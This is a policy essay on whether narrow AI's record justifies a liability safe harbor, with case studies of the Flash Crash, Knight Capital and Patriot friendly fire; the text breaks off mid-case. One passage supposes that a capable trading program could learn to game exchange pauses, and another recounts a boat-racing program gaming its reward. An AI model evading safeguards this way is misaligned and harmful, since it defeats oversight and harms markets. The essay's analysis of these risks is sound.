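# Does the absence of narrow-AI catastrophes so far support a safe harbor for narrow AI?

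## The proposed safe harbor and the argument from the record

Under ordinary, fault-based liability, someone hurt by a product or an activity usually has to show that the defendant was careless or otherwise at fault. Strict liability drops that requirement for a few activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, so whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm however careful they were. Some recent American proposals would extend strict liability to the developers of the most powerful AI systems. They also contain a safe harbor, a rule that keeps whoever meets its conditions under ordinary liability.

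Narrow systems are the obvious candidates for a safe harbor. A narrow system performs a fixed, limited range of tasks that its makers designed or trained it for, such as playing chess or driving a car. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, performs many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. Many narrow systems are also autonomous, meaning that they take consequential actions without a person approving each one. Programs buy and sell shares, air-defense batteries fire at incoming missiles, and computer worms copy themselves from machine to machine. Such systems have been around for decades. If none of them has caused a catastrophe, that looks like a reason to leave narrow systems under ordinary law, but the strength of that reason depends on why no catastrophe happened.

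### Aguirre's proposal

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a fairly detailed safe harbor for narrow AI. The essay mainly argues against building AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, a region he calls the "triple-intersection".

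For systems in that region, Aguirre wants strict, joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim hold all the responsible parties liable and leaves them to divide the liability among themselves. Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He thinks fault-based liability is too weak here because fault is hard to trace in a system whose workings nobody understands and to which many firms contributed, and because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies.

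Outside the region, liability goes back to the ordinary, fault-based kind. Appendix C of the essay gives the grounds on which a developer can claim this:

- The system is *weak*: roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which its makers intend it.
- It is *narrow*: it has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations", for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
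- It is *passive*: even after modest modification, it can do very little in the way of taking actions or complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement.
- It uses little computing power, at least ten times less than the hard caps Aguirre would impose on all AI.
- It comes with a guarantee of safety and controllability, either a proof or a risk analysis that shows negligible expected harm.

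Aguirre joins these grounds with "and/or", so one is enough. A system can therefore qualify by being narrow, even if it is far better than any human at its one job and works fully autonomously. The developer must still apply. Except on the computing-power ground, which needs only credible estimates, this means writing a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system meets the standard) and having it approved by an agency or an auditor with an agency's credentials. Aguirre gives the example of the self-driving car, which would remain under the considerable regulation it already faces but would not be subject to enhanced liability.

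Aguirre doubts that liability, which applies after harm occurs, can prevent large-scale harm by itself, so he adds a licensing scheme that applies beforehand. Appendix D sorts systems into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
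| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case with guaranteed bounds, a kill switch nobody can remove, and other specifications |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

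Aguirre lists autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots as examples of strong autonomy, and he lists autonomous vehicles among the systems that lack strong generality. A trading bot that only trades also lacks it. The tier for these systems therefore depends on intelligence, which he counts as strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. So a mediocre driving system belongs in RT-1, and one that drives as well as an expert belongs in RT-2, where it needs an approved safety case and outside audits before anyone may deploy it. For the most capable narrow systems, then, the safe harbor only reduces the developer's liability after an accident and leaves the scrutiny before deployment in place.

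He also makes one exception that has nothing to do with counting properties. An expert virology system would be strong in intelligence alone, which puts it in RT-1. Aguirre writes that it should probably go higher "even if narrow and passive". The remark is in a footnote and concerns licensing only. Appendix C has no matching exception, so on its wording the developer of that system could still claim fault-based liability, on two grounds at once. The worry behind the footnote is older than the essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) already asked for limits on training narrow systems on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could also help someone do serious damage. (The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Aguirre is affiliated with it, and describes his essay as his own opinion but compatible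 with its position.)

His precedent for graded liability is a slightly awkward fit for a safe harbor based on narrowness. He cites the transport of hazardous materials, where American law imposes strict liability for explosives, gasoline, poisons and infectious agents. That liability depends on how much harm a material can do if it escapes, not on how many different things it can do.

### The model bills of July 2026

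The Future of Life Institute has since published two model bills for state legislatures, both by Alex Tsalidis, and they treat narrow systems more simply. The stricter one, by Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. The milder one, by Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat frontier models as products and make developers, distributors and deployers answerable for defects in them. Both apply only to models that can perform tasks across at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning. Both leave out a model that serves exclusively for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment". (In the strict liability bill the exclusion refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill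 never defines, but the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, confirms that the bill excludes narrow, single-task tools.)

Aguirre's safe harbor requires a developer to apply and someone to check the application. The bills instead make narrowness part of the definition of what the law covers, so developers file nothing, and the first person to test a company's claim to be narrow may be a judge, after the catastrophe. The strict liability bill also has no autonomy test, and mentions autonomy only to bar a developer from pleading that the model acted on its own. Neither bill has a virology exception, so a system confined to a laboratory and built for one well-defined task in pathogen design would seem to fall outside both, though Aguirre wanted to move such a system up a tier.

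The boundaries of the exclusion are less clear than the summary suggests. "Analysis" and "planning" are broad words, and a lawyer could argue that a trading program does both and so spans two domains. The program would then have to qualify for the single-task exclusion, which would require a court to agree that a stock market is a constrained environment. The same difficulty arises for a self-driving car in city traffic. Both bills also exclude conventional software that runs on predetermined rules, which matters for any argument from history because a fair amount of that history involves hand-written rules. Software outside the bills is still subject to other law, since each bill preserves existing claims, such as those for negligence and defective products.

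The strict liability bill is useful for another reason. Arguments about whether narrow AI has ever caused a "catastrophe" go nowhere without a definition, and the bill supplies one. Harm is catastrophic if it includes any of these:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
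- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over any twelve months across all of a single developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. A system that kills two people a week therefore passes the threshold within a year, although no single accident comes near it. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, which leaves much to the court's judgment. Nothing in the list clearly covers small losses of money or peace of mind spread across many people, so it is doubtful whether such diffuse harms count.

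Other drafters have chosen figures of the same order. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* that Anthropic proposed a bill whose threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages. There is less agreement about whom a safe harbor should protect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection would depend on disclosure, regardless of how broad the developer's AI is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, focuses on preventing harm rather than on liability. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems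 it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

### The argument, premise by premise

With a threshold in hand, the argument from the record can be put like this:

1. Narrow autonomous systems have operated for decades in places where mistakes cost lives or a great deal of money.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe, as the threshold defines it.
3. They have operated so much that, if they were prone to catastrophe, one would probably have happened by now.
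4. What kept the record clean was their narrowness.
5. Future narrow systems, including far more capable ones, will be like the past ones in whatever respect kept the record clean.
6. So narrow autonomous systems as a class are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the law can safely leave them under ordinary liability.

The second premise is factual, and which cases pass the threshold is not settled in advance. The third is statistical. It needs a count of miles, flights or years of operation, because without one a clean record could just be luck. The fourth and fifth have the most problems. A clean record could have several causes, and only some of them will remain when the systems get much better.

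Aguirre rests his case mainly on the danger of combining the three properties and does not argue from the record. He cites cars and trading bots as examples of a category and claims nothing about their accident history. A bad record for narrow systems would therefore weaken the case for his safe harbor but not his main thesis, and a clean record would do little to establish that thesis.

He also has reservations about what he calls Tool AI, meaning AI that stays a controllable instrument. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep the Future Human website, he puts an auction-bidding bot and the Go program AlphaGo among the least problematic systems, but says that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. He adds that tools aren't inherently unsafe, but they aren't inherently safe either, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.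 His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". For autonomous tools he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Decades of operation might supply that reason, but only if the same kind of system had operated under the same conditions.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closest to making the argument from the record. The paper was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they have kept control of earlier machines. They argue that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that where one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers are good at building "tightly scoped automated tools" for the fast parts while humans control the whole. They also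 think safety caused Waymo's success in driverless cars. Waymo, which reportedly had the strongest safety culture, became the market leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety reputations and dropped out.

This argument infers a manageable future from a good record, and it relies only partly on tight scope. The reactor example also has people in charge of the plant, and the driving example has regulators who could revoke a license. The two authors leave military AI out of their analysis entirely, which excludes some of the most dangerous narrow autonomous systems in existence. They also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because, in their view, AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of past cases similar enough to predict the next one. They direct this objection at people who put the risk high, but it applies equally to anyone who would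 put it low based on past trading programs and autopilots.

Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) comes closer still to the argument from the record. It points out that programmers have for years had free tools that find security flaws at a scale no human can match. Fuzzers feed a program odd inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead a program down which path. These are narrow tools with superhuman ability, and society absorbed them without extraordinary government measures. The essay suggests that society may be able to absorb language models in the same way.

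This example supports the argument best, because the tools were highly capable. But Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the outcome to resilience, not to the tools being narrow. They say defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, while companies paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at patching. They also concede that in the early internet years, worms did billions of dollars in damage and fifteen-year-olds knocked major shopping sites offline.

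In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes the first essay's step from past to future. She argues that AI could have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies, and calls the inference a non sequitur. Her objection concerns AI in general and has less force for narrow systems, since a better autopilot is plainly continuous with a worse one in the task it performs. The open question in premise 5 is whether it is also continuous in its risks.

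### Three explanations for a quiet past

Suppose a program balances supply and demand on part of an electricity grid and has never caused a serious blackout in twenty years. At least three explanations are possible, and they can all be partly true.

One is narrowness. The program can only adjust the flow of power, so it can't make mistakes or do damage by taking up some other activity.

Another is that something outside the program caught its errors. An operator on shift noticed odd readings and took over, or a breaker tripped before the fault could spread. The operator is a human backstop, a person who is in a position to notice a failing system and can stop it or undo its effects. The breaker is an engineered backstop, a device or rule that limits harm without a human decision.

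The program also may not have been capable enough to be dangerous. Its owners trusted it with only one district and small adjustments, and its errors were crude and easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor use this explanation in one place. They discuss a boat-racing program that learned to circle forever and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race, and they expect that agents designed this way will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. That prediction is about capability, since the boat program was as narrow as a system can be and still pursued the wrong goal.

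Suppose the grid program became a hundred times more capable but kept the same task. If narrowness explains the twenty quiet years, the next twenty should be quiet too, and a safe harbor for narrow systems is well founded. If backstops explain them, future safety depends on whether the backstops keep up. An operator who had ten minutes to react to the old program may have half a second with the new one, and after years without an alarm the owners may have cut the night shift. If backstops are the explanation, the law should therefore give them priority over the breadth of the system. The product liability bill already directs courts to consider whether operators could intervene in time, given the speed and reversibility of what the model does, and a control that is impractical under realistic conditions doesn't clear the developer.

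If modest capability explains the absence of catastrophes so far, the record is close to worthless as a guide to the new program, because the improvement removes what kept people safe. The record may even mislead. A better program earns more trust, so its owners give it control of the whole grid. It still has a single task, but that task now affects millions of people. Narrowness limits the kinds of things a system can do but not how much harm it can do with them, which is presumably why Aguirre wrote his footnote about virology.

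In the past, these three causes mostly came together. Older autonomous systems were narrow and not very capable, and they usually had people or cut-outs around them, so we can't tell which cause was responsible just by counting years without a catastrophe. The details of particular failures sometimes help, because when a narrow system did go wrong, it's often possible to establish what stopped the harm.

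## The 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital loss

Securities trading is a good place to start checking the record because its detailed data often let investigators establish what happened second by second, as they did for two American failures. On May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Every program in both cases was narrow, able only to place, change and cancel orders.

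### May 6, 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a joint report on September 30, 2010, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of the report's executive summary. All times below are in New York time.

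The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors had worried all day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%, and the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. With fewer buy orders waiting, a large sale would push the price down further than usual.

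At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. (The report doesn't name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the widely reported name, Waddell & Reed Financial.) The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, because it entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time.

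In a calm market, a volume target keeps a big seller from swamping other traders, but on May 6 it created a feedback loop. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. Because the fund's program was targeting 9% of volume, this extra trading made it sell faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too.

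At 2:45:13 the high-frequency firms began trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling during the recovery, until about 2:51.

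The worst disruption in individual shares came later. The sudden fall triggered pauses that many trading firms had built into their programs. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much risk their firms were carrying and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms offered worse prices or left the market. Others went back to trading by hand and could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

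Some sell orders then met no real buyers. The only quotes left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price to meet a duty to keep quoting. Shares in some large companies traded for a penny, and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, canceled every trade made 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 price. The cancellations covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities.

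At its low point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). That is far more than the $1 billion in property damage in the catastrophe threshold, but it may not count, because the market recovered most of the loss within minutes and a fall in share prices isn't obviously damage to property. A better argument for calling the crash a catastrophe is that the stock market is critical infrastructure and 20 minutes of nonsense prices disrupted it significantly, though a court could rule either way on that.

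### The dispute over causes

The joint report treats the fund's sale as the trigger, in a market that was already fragile. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disagreed the next day. It said that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that more than half of the fund's selling came after the price had started to rise. The regulators' figures also show this, with about 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45 and the other 40,000 in the roughly six minutes after the pause. The program therefore sold faster while the price was rising than while it was falling.

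That's a good argument against blaming the program alone. The percentages of volume are less convincing, because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. A better measure is net buying and selling by investors with lasting reasons to trade. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's program alone sold 35,000, more than the gap of about 30,000. CME also had an interest in the answer, since it runs the market.

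What about the high-frequency firms? Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, had access to every E-Mini transaction from May 3 to 6, with the account behind it. They compared, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with prices on the three ordinary days and during the crash. For the high-frequency firms the relationship did not significantly change as prices fell. For slower market makers it did. The holdings of both groups together never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too little to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the fastest programs apparently did on May 6 what they did every day, which was to take small positions and pass them on quickly. (The paper is not independent confirmation of the joint report, whose account of the E-Mini partly rests on an early version of it.)

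The same paper lists rival accounts. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders designed to trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were designed to do so. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-Mini and the matching stock fund may have broken down during the crash.

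Five years after the crash, the CFTC named a new suspect, a trader in London called Navinder Singh Sarao. He had been "spoofing", which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misjudge supply and demand. According to the consent order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and kept moving them so that they almost never traded. On May 6 it changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders.

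The timing makes it hard to give him the main blame. He canceled his sell orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, and removing them should, if anything, have supported the price. He may still have contributed if two hours of false selling pressure had already put buyers off. But the order also found that he successfully manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days, and none of those days is known for a crash. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention after he had helped prosecutors catch others. The Los Angeles Times wrote only that his bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

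The fund's sale doesn't explain the crash on its own either, because the E-Mini market had taken two one-day sales of that size or larger in the previous twelve months. High-frequency trading was also common, as were afternoons when traders were nervous. The crash seems to have required all three together. That is a problem for the argument from the record, because on the morning of May 6 each program could have had a long history of harmless operation.

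### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

There is no such uncertainty about the causes of the Knight loss. One firm's software failed, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to particular servers and pieces of work. The document is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything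 switched it on.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight planned to replace Power Peg with new code for the scheme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing it was safe as long as the old code was gone. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

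At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system began sending a group of staff automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router, so the router kept sending orders. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

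Senior staff at Knight saw when the market opened that a large position was building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large position was coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

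One of their attempts made the problem much worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, apparently because they suspected it was the cause. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders carrying the flag now activated it there too.

Knight's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold and fell mostly on Knight, although other traders also got better or worse prices than they should have. But the loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate it would have passed $1 billion in about an hour and 40 minutes, well within the six and a half hours that American exchanges are open each day. This is a rough estimate, since the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

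### What stopped each failure

In the futures market, the five-second pause is the most likely reason prices stopped falling. CME Group compared the E-Mini with the equivalent product on the stock market, which had no such safeguard. The two moved almost together until the pause, when the E-Mini stopped falling and the stock product continued its steep decline. This isn't proof, because it is one event and the exchange was defending its own safeguard. Buyers might also have returned without the pause once prices had fallen 5% in under five minutes. Still, the joint report also places the turn at the pause, and five seconds is too short for people to confer, so the pause worked as an engineered backstop.

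In the stock market, people were mostly responsible for the recovery. Traders checked their data and resumed trading, and officials canceled the worst trades that evening. They could do this because a trade is a record that an exchange can reverse a few hours later. But someone who had sold at half the proper price got nothing back, because the cutoff for cancellation was a price 60% away from the proper one.

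Each firm's own pause was a reasonable precaution for that firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. An engineered backstop that protects its owner can therefore make things worse for everyone else, at least if many owners install the same kind.

People at Knight ended the failure, but slowly and only after they had spread it. Nothing connected the firm's capital to its orders, so running out of money didn't stop the router. Knight had serious capital problems afterward, and by July 2013 its parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

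The order router's limited task kept the damage financial, since a router can't do much besides trade, but it didn't limit the size of the loss. The crudeness of the fault probably helped more. Power Peg built up such absurd positions that senior staff noticed them at the opening, even with a poor monitoring screen. A program that made smaller and more plausible mistakes could have gone on for longer.

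### Why a pause works, and on what

CME's safeguard guards against chain reactions among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's computer checks whether such a chain would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points either way, or a little over half a percent on that day. If so, it stops all trades for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then holds an auction to set a single opening price, as it does at the start of each day, and returns to normal trading.

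The five-second pause in trading broke the feedback loops of May 6 because they depended on trades. The high-frequency firms could no longer pass contracts to one another, and the fund's program, which matched its sales to recent volume, had no new volume to count. Meanwhile, buyers could enter orders without the price moving further.

None of these programs could plan for the pause. Suppose one could, and its only task was to sell a large holding at the best price. It might rush to sell just before the price reached the limit, which would make the pause more likely. It might move its selling to a connected market that was still open, as the stock market was on May 6. Or it could enter orders during the pause to influence the auction, then withdraw them just before the exchange set the price.

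Programs already exploit market rules in this way when someone designs them to. Sarao had a second program that, to his specification, placed large orders to influence the price and used CME's rules on which orders trade first to keep them at the back of the queue. A more capable system trained only to make trading profits might find similar methods without anybody writing them in, and it would still be a narrow system. The success of the pause in 2010 is therefore decent evidence that safeguards work against programs that follow simple rules, but much weaker evidence that they work against programs that learn how the safeguards operate.

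### The new rules and later episodes

Regulators responded quickly to the Flash Crash. The market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading after a very large fall, had not gone off on May 6. According to FOW, from June 10, 2010, trading in any S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In September the exchanges extended this rule to about a thousand stocks and some exchange-traded funds, and adopted clearer rules for canceling erroneous trades. The SEC also considered price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let trading continue within it. American exchanges began using them in 2013.

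Knight's failure was an early test of the stock-by-stock breakers, which react to sudden price moves. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, but a move of that size spread over 45 minutes might not trip a breaker that looks back only five minutes. In most of the 154 stocks, the price effect was smaller. The danger came from the size of Knight's own position, which price limits don't measure.

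In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule from the day it took effect in July 2011 until the failure more than a year later. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they met the rule, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certification, which because of a drafting error stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

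Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for others like it. After the 2012 loss, the SEC required an independent consultant to review how Knight installed software and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders. The order of events matters for a safe harbor. The right rule existed before the accident, but Knight judged itself compliant, and enforcement came 14 months after the loss. An outside reviewer of the kind Aguirre wants might have asked about the router, but only if the reviewer looked beyond Knight's own list of controls.

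Sudden price breaks continued after the new rules, and small ones had long been common. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites a set of 18,520 very brief crashes or spikes in individual prices. Nearly all such events pass without lasting harm, so they could count as reassurance or as thousands of small warnings. On October 15, 2014, flash events occurred in the market for American government debt, which the circuit breakers on individual stocks did not cover. Kirilenko and colleagues write that these events reopened the debate about automated markets and that such events may be part of a "new normal".

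South Korea has since used market-wide pauses repeatedly. On June 26, 2026, the Korea Exchange stopped share trading for 20 minutes after the main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% from the previous close. It was the exchange's fifth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The eighth came on July 29, according to another Korea Times story with the same headline. On October 15, both of the country's main share markets stopped trading for 20 minutes (Silva, 2026, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*).

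The breakers went off as designed, but these events were different from the Flash Crash. The summer reports describe investors selling technology shares, to take profits in June and out of doubt about spending on AI in July, and they don't mention a runaway program. In 2010 the price was plainly wrong, and a short pause gave buyers time to correct it. When investors have changed their minds about what shares are worth, they may be just as keen to sell after a 20-minute pause. The halts in Seoul are therefore weak evidence of how well a pause contains faulty software. They do give traders, and any program trained on market data, far more examples of how prices move around a halt than anyone had in 2010.

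Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the National Stock Exchange of India, blamed trading algorithms for the October 2026 turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. Lai (2026), in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*, reports that Chauhan advised traders to retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. He was in effect asking for programs that adapt to the exchange's rules, which the fund's program of 2010 could not do.

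## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a harsher case than the trading programs because nobody can undo a missile strike, while an exchange can cancel a bad trade the same evening. The system is narrow, since it only finds, identifies and destroys things in the air, and it is autonomous in one of its two modes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one, killing all three people aboard.

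### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. A computer tracks whatever the radar picks up and classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile. The classification is based partly on the object's flight path and partly on whether it answers a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF).

Much of the public account of what happens next comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the battery needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can prevent a mistake in either mode, but if the operator is distracted, confused or too slow to act, the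 missile launches only in automatic mode.

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies that high, and hesitating could let a warhead destroy a city. The Patriot works lower down, in skies that may be full of friendly aircraft. In his early studies, Hawley found the logic too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

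### Close calls, then more trust

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of batteries nearly firing on their own side because the computer misclassified or misidentified what it was tracking, though none did fire. According to Hawley, the Army came home very pleased with the Patriot, grew complacent and began to rely on the automatic mode. It also reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated systems and urged caution, but his warning had no effect.

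The close calls were not the only warning. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviews two decades of the Army's work on fitting the system to the soldiers who use it. A series of tests before 2003 had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it saw. Evaluators tended to dismiss the resulting human errors as isolated training problems that units could fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them. By 2003 the culture around the Patriot favored "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." (Sociologists call this sort of drift normalization of deviance.)

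Hawley's account is partly a memoir, and he has a stake in having been right in 1992. The evidence for the 1991 close calls is also anecdotal. The test results are better evidence because testers recorded them before anyone had been killed.

By early March 2003, the Patriot had been in service for 19 years and had gone through a war without hitting any friendly aircraft. A defender of its automatic mode could have cited that record as evidence of safety. If Hawley is right, the record added to the danger, because the Army concluded from it that the crews mattered less and then weakened the human oversight on which the record had partly depended.

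### The Tornado

On March 22, 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 11:48 p.m., a Patriot missile hit the second jet as it descended toward its base, killing both crew members. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reconstructs the shootdown, mainly from the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

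The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's. The criteria for this class were broad because the Army deploys the Patriot around the world and wants it to recognize many kinds of missile. A descending jet that didn't answer the radio challenge met these criteria. The board thought they should have covered only the threats known to be in the region.

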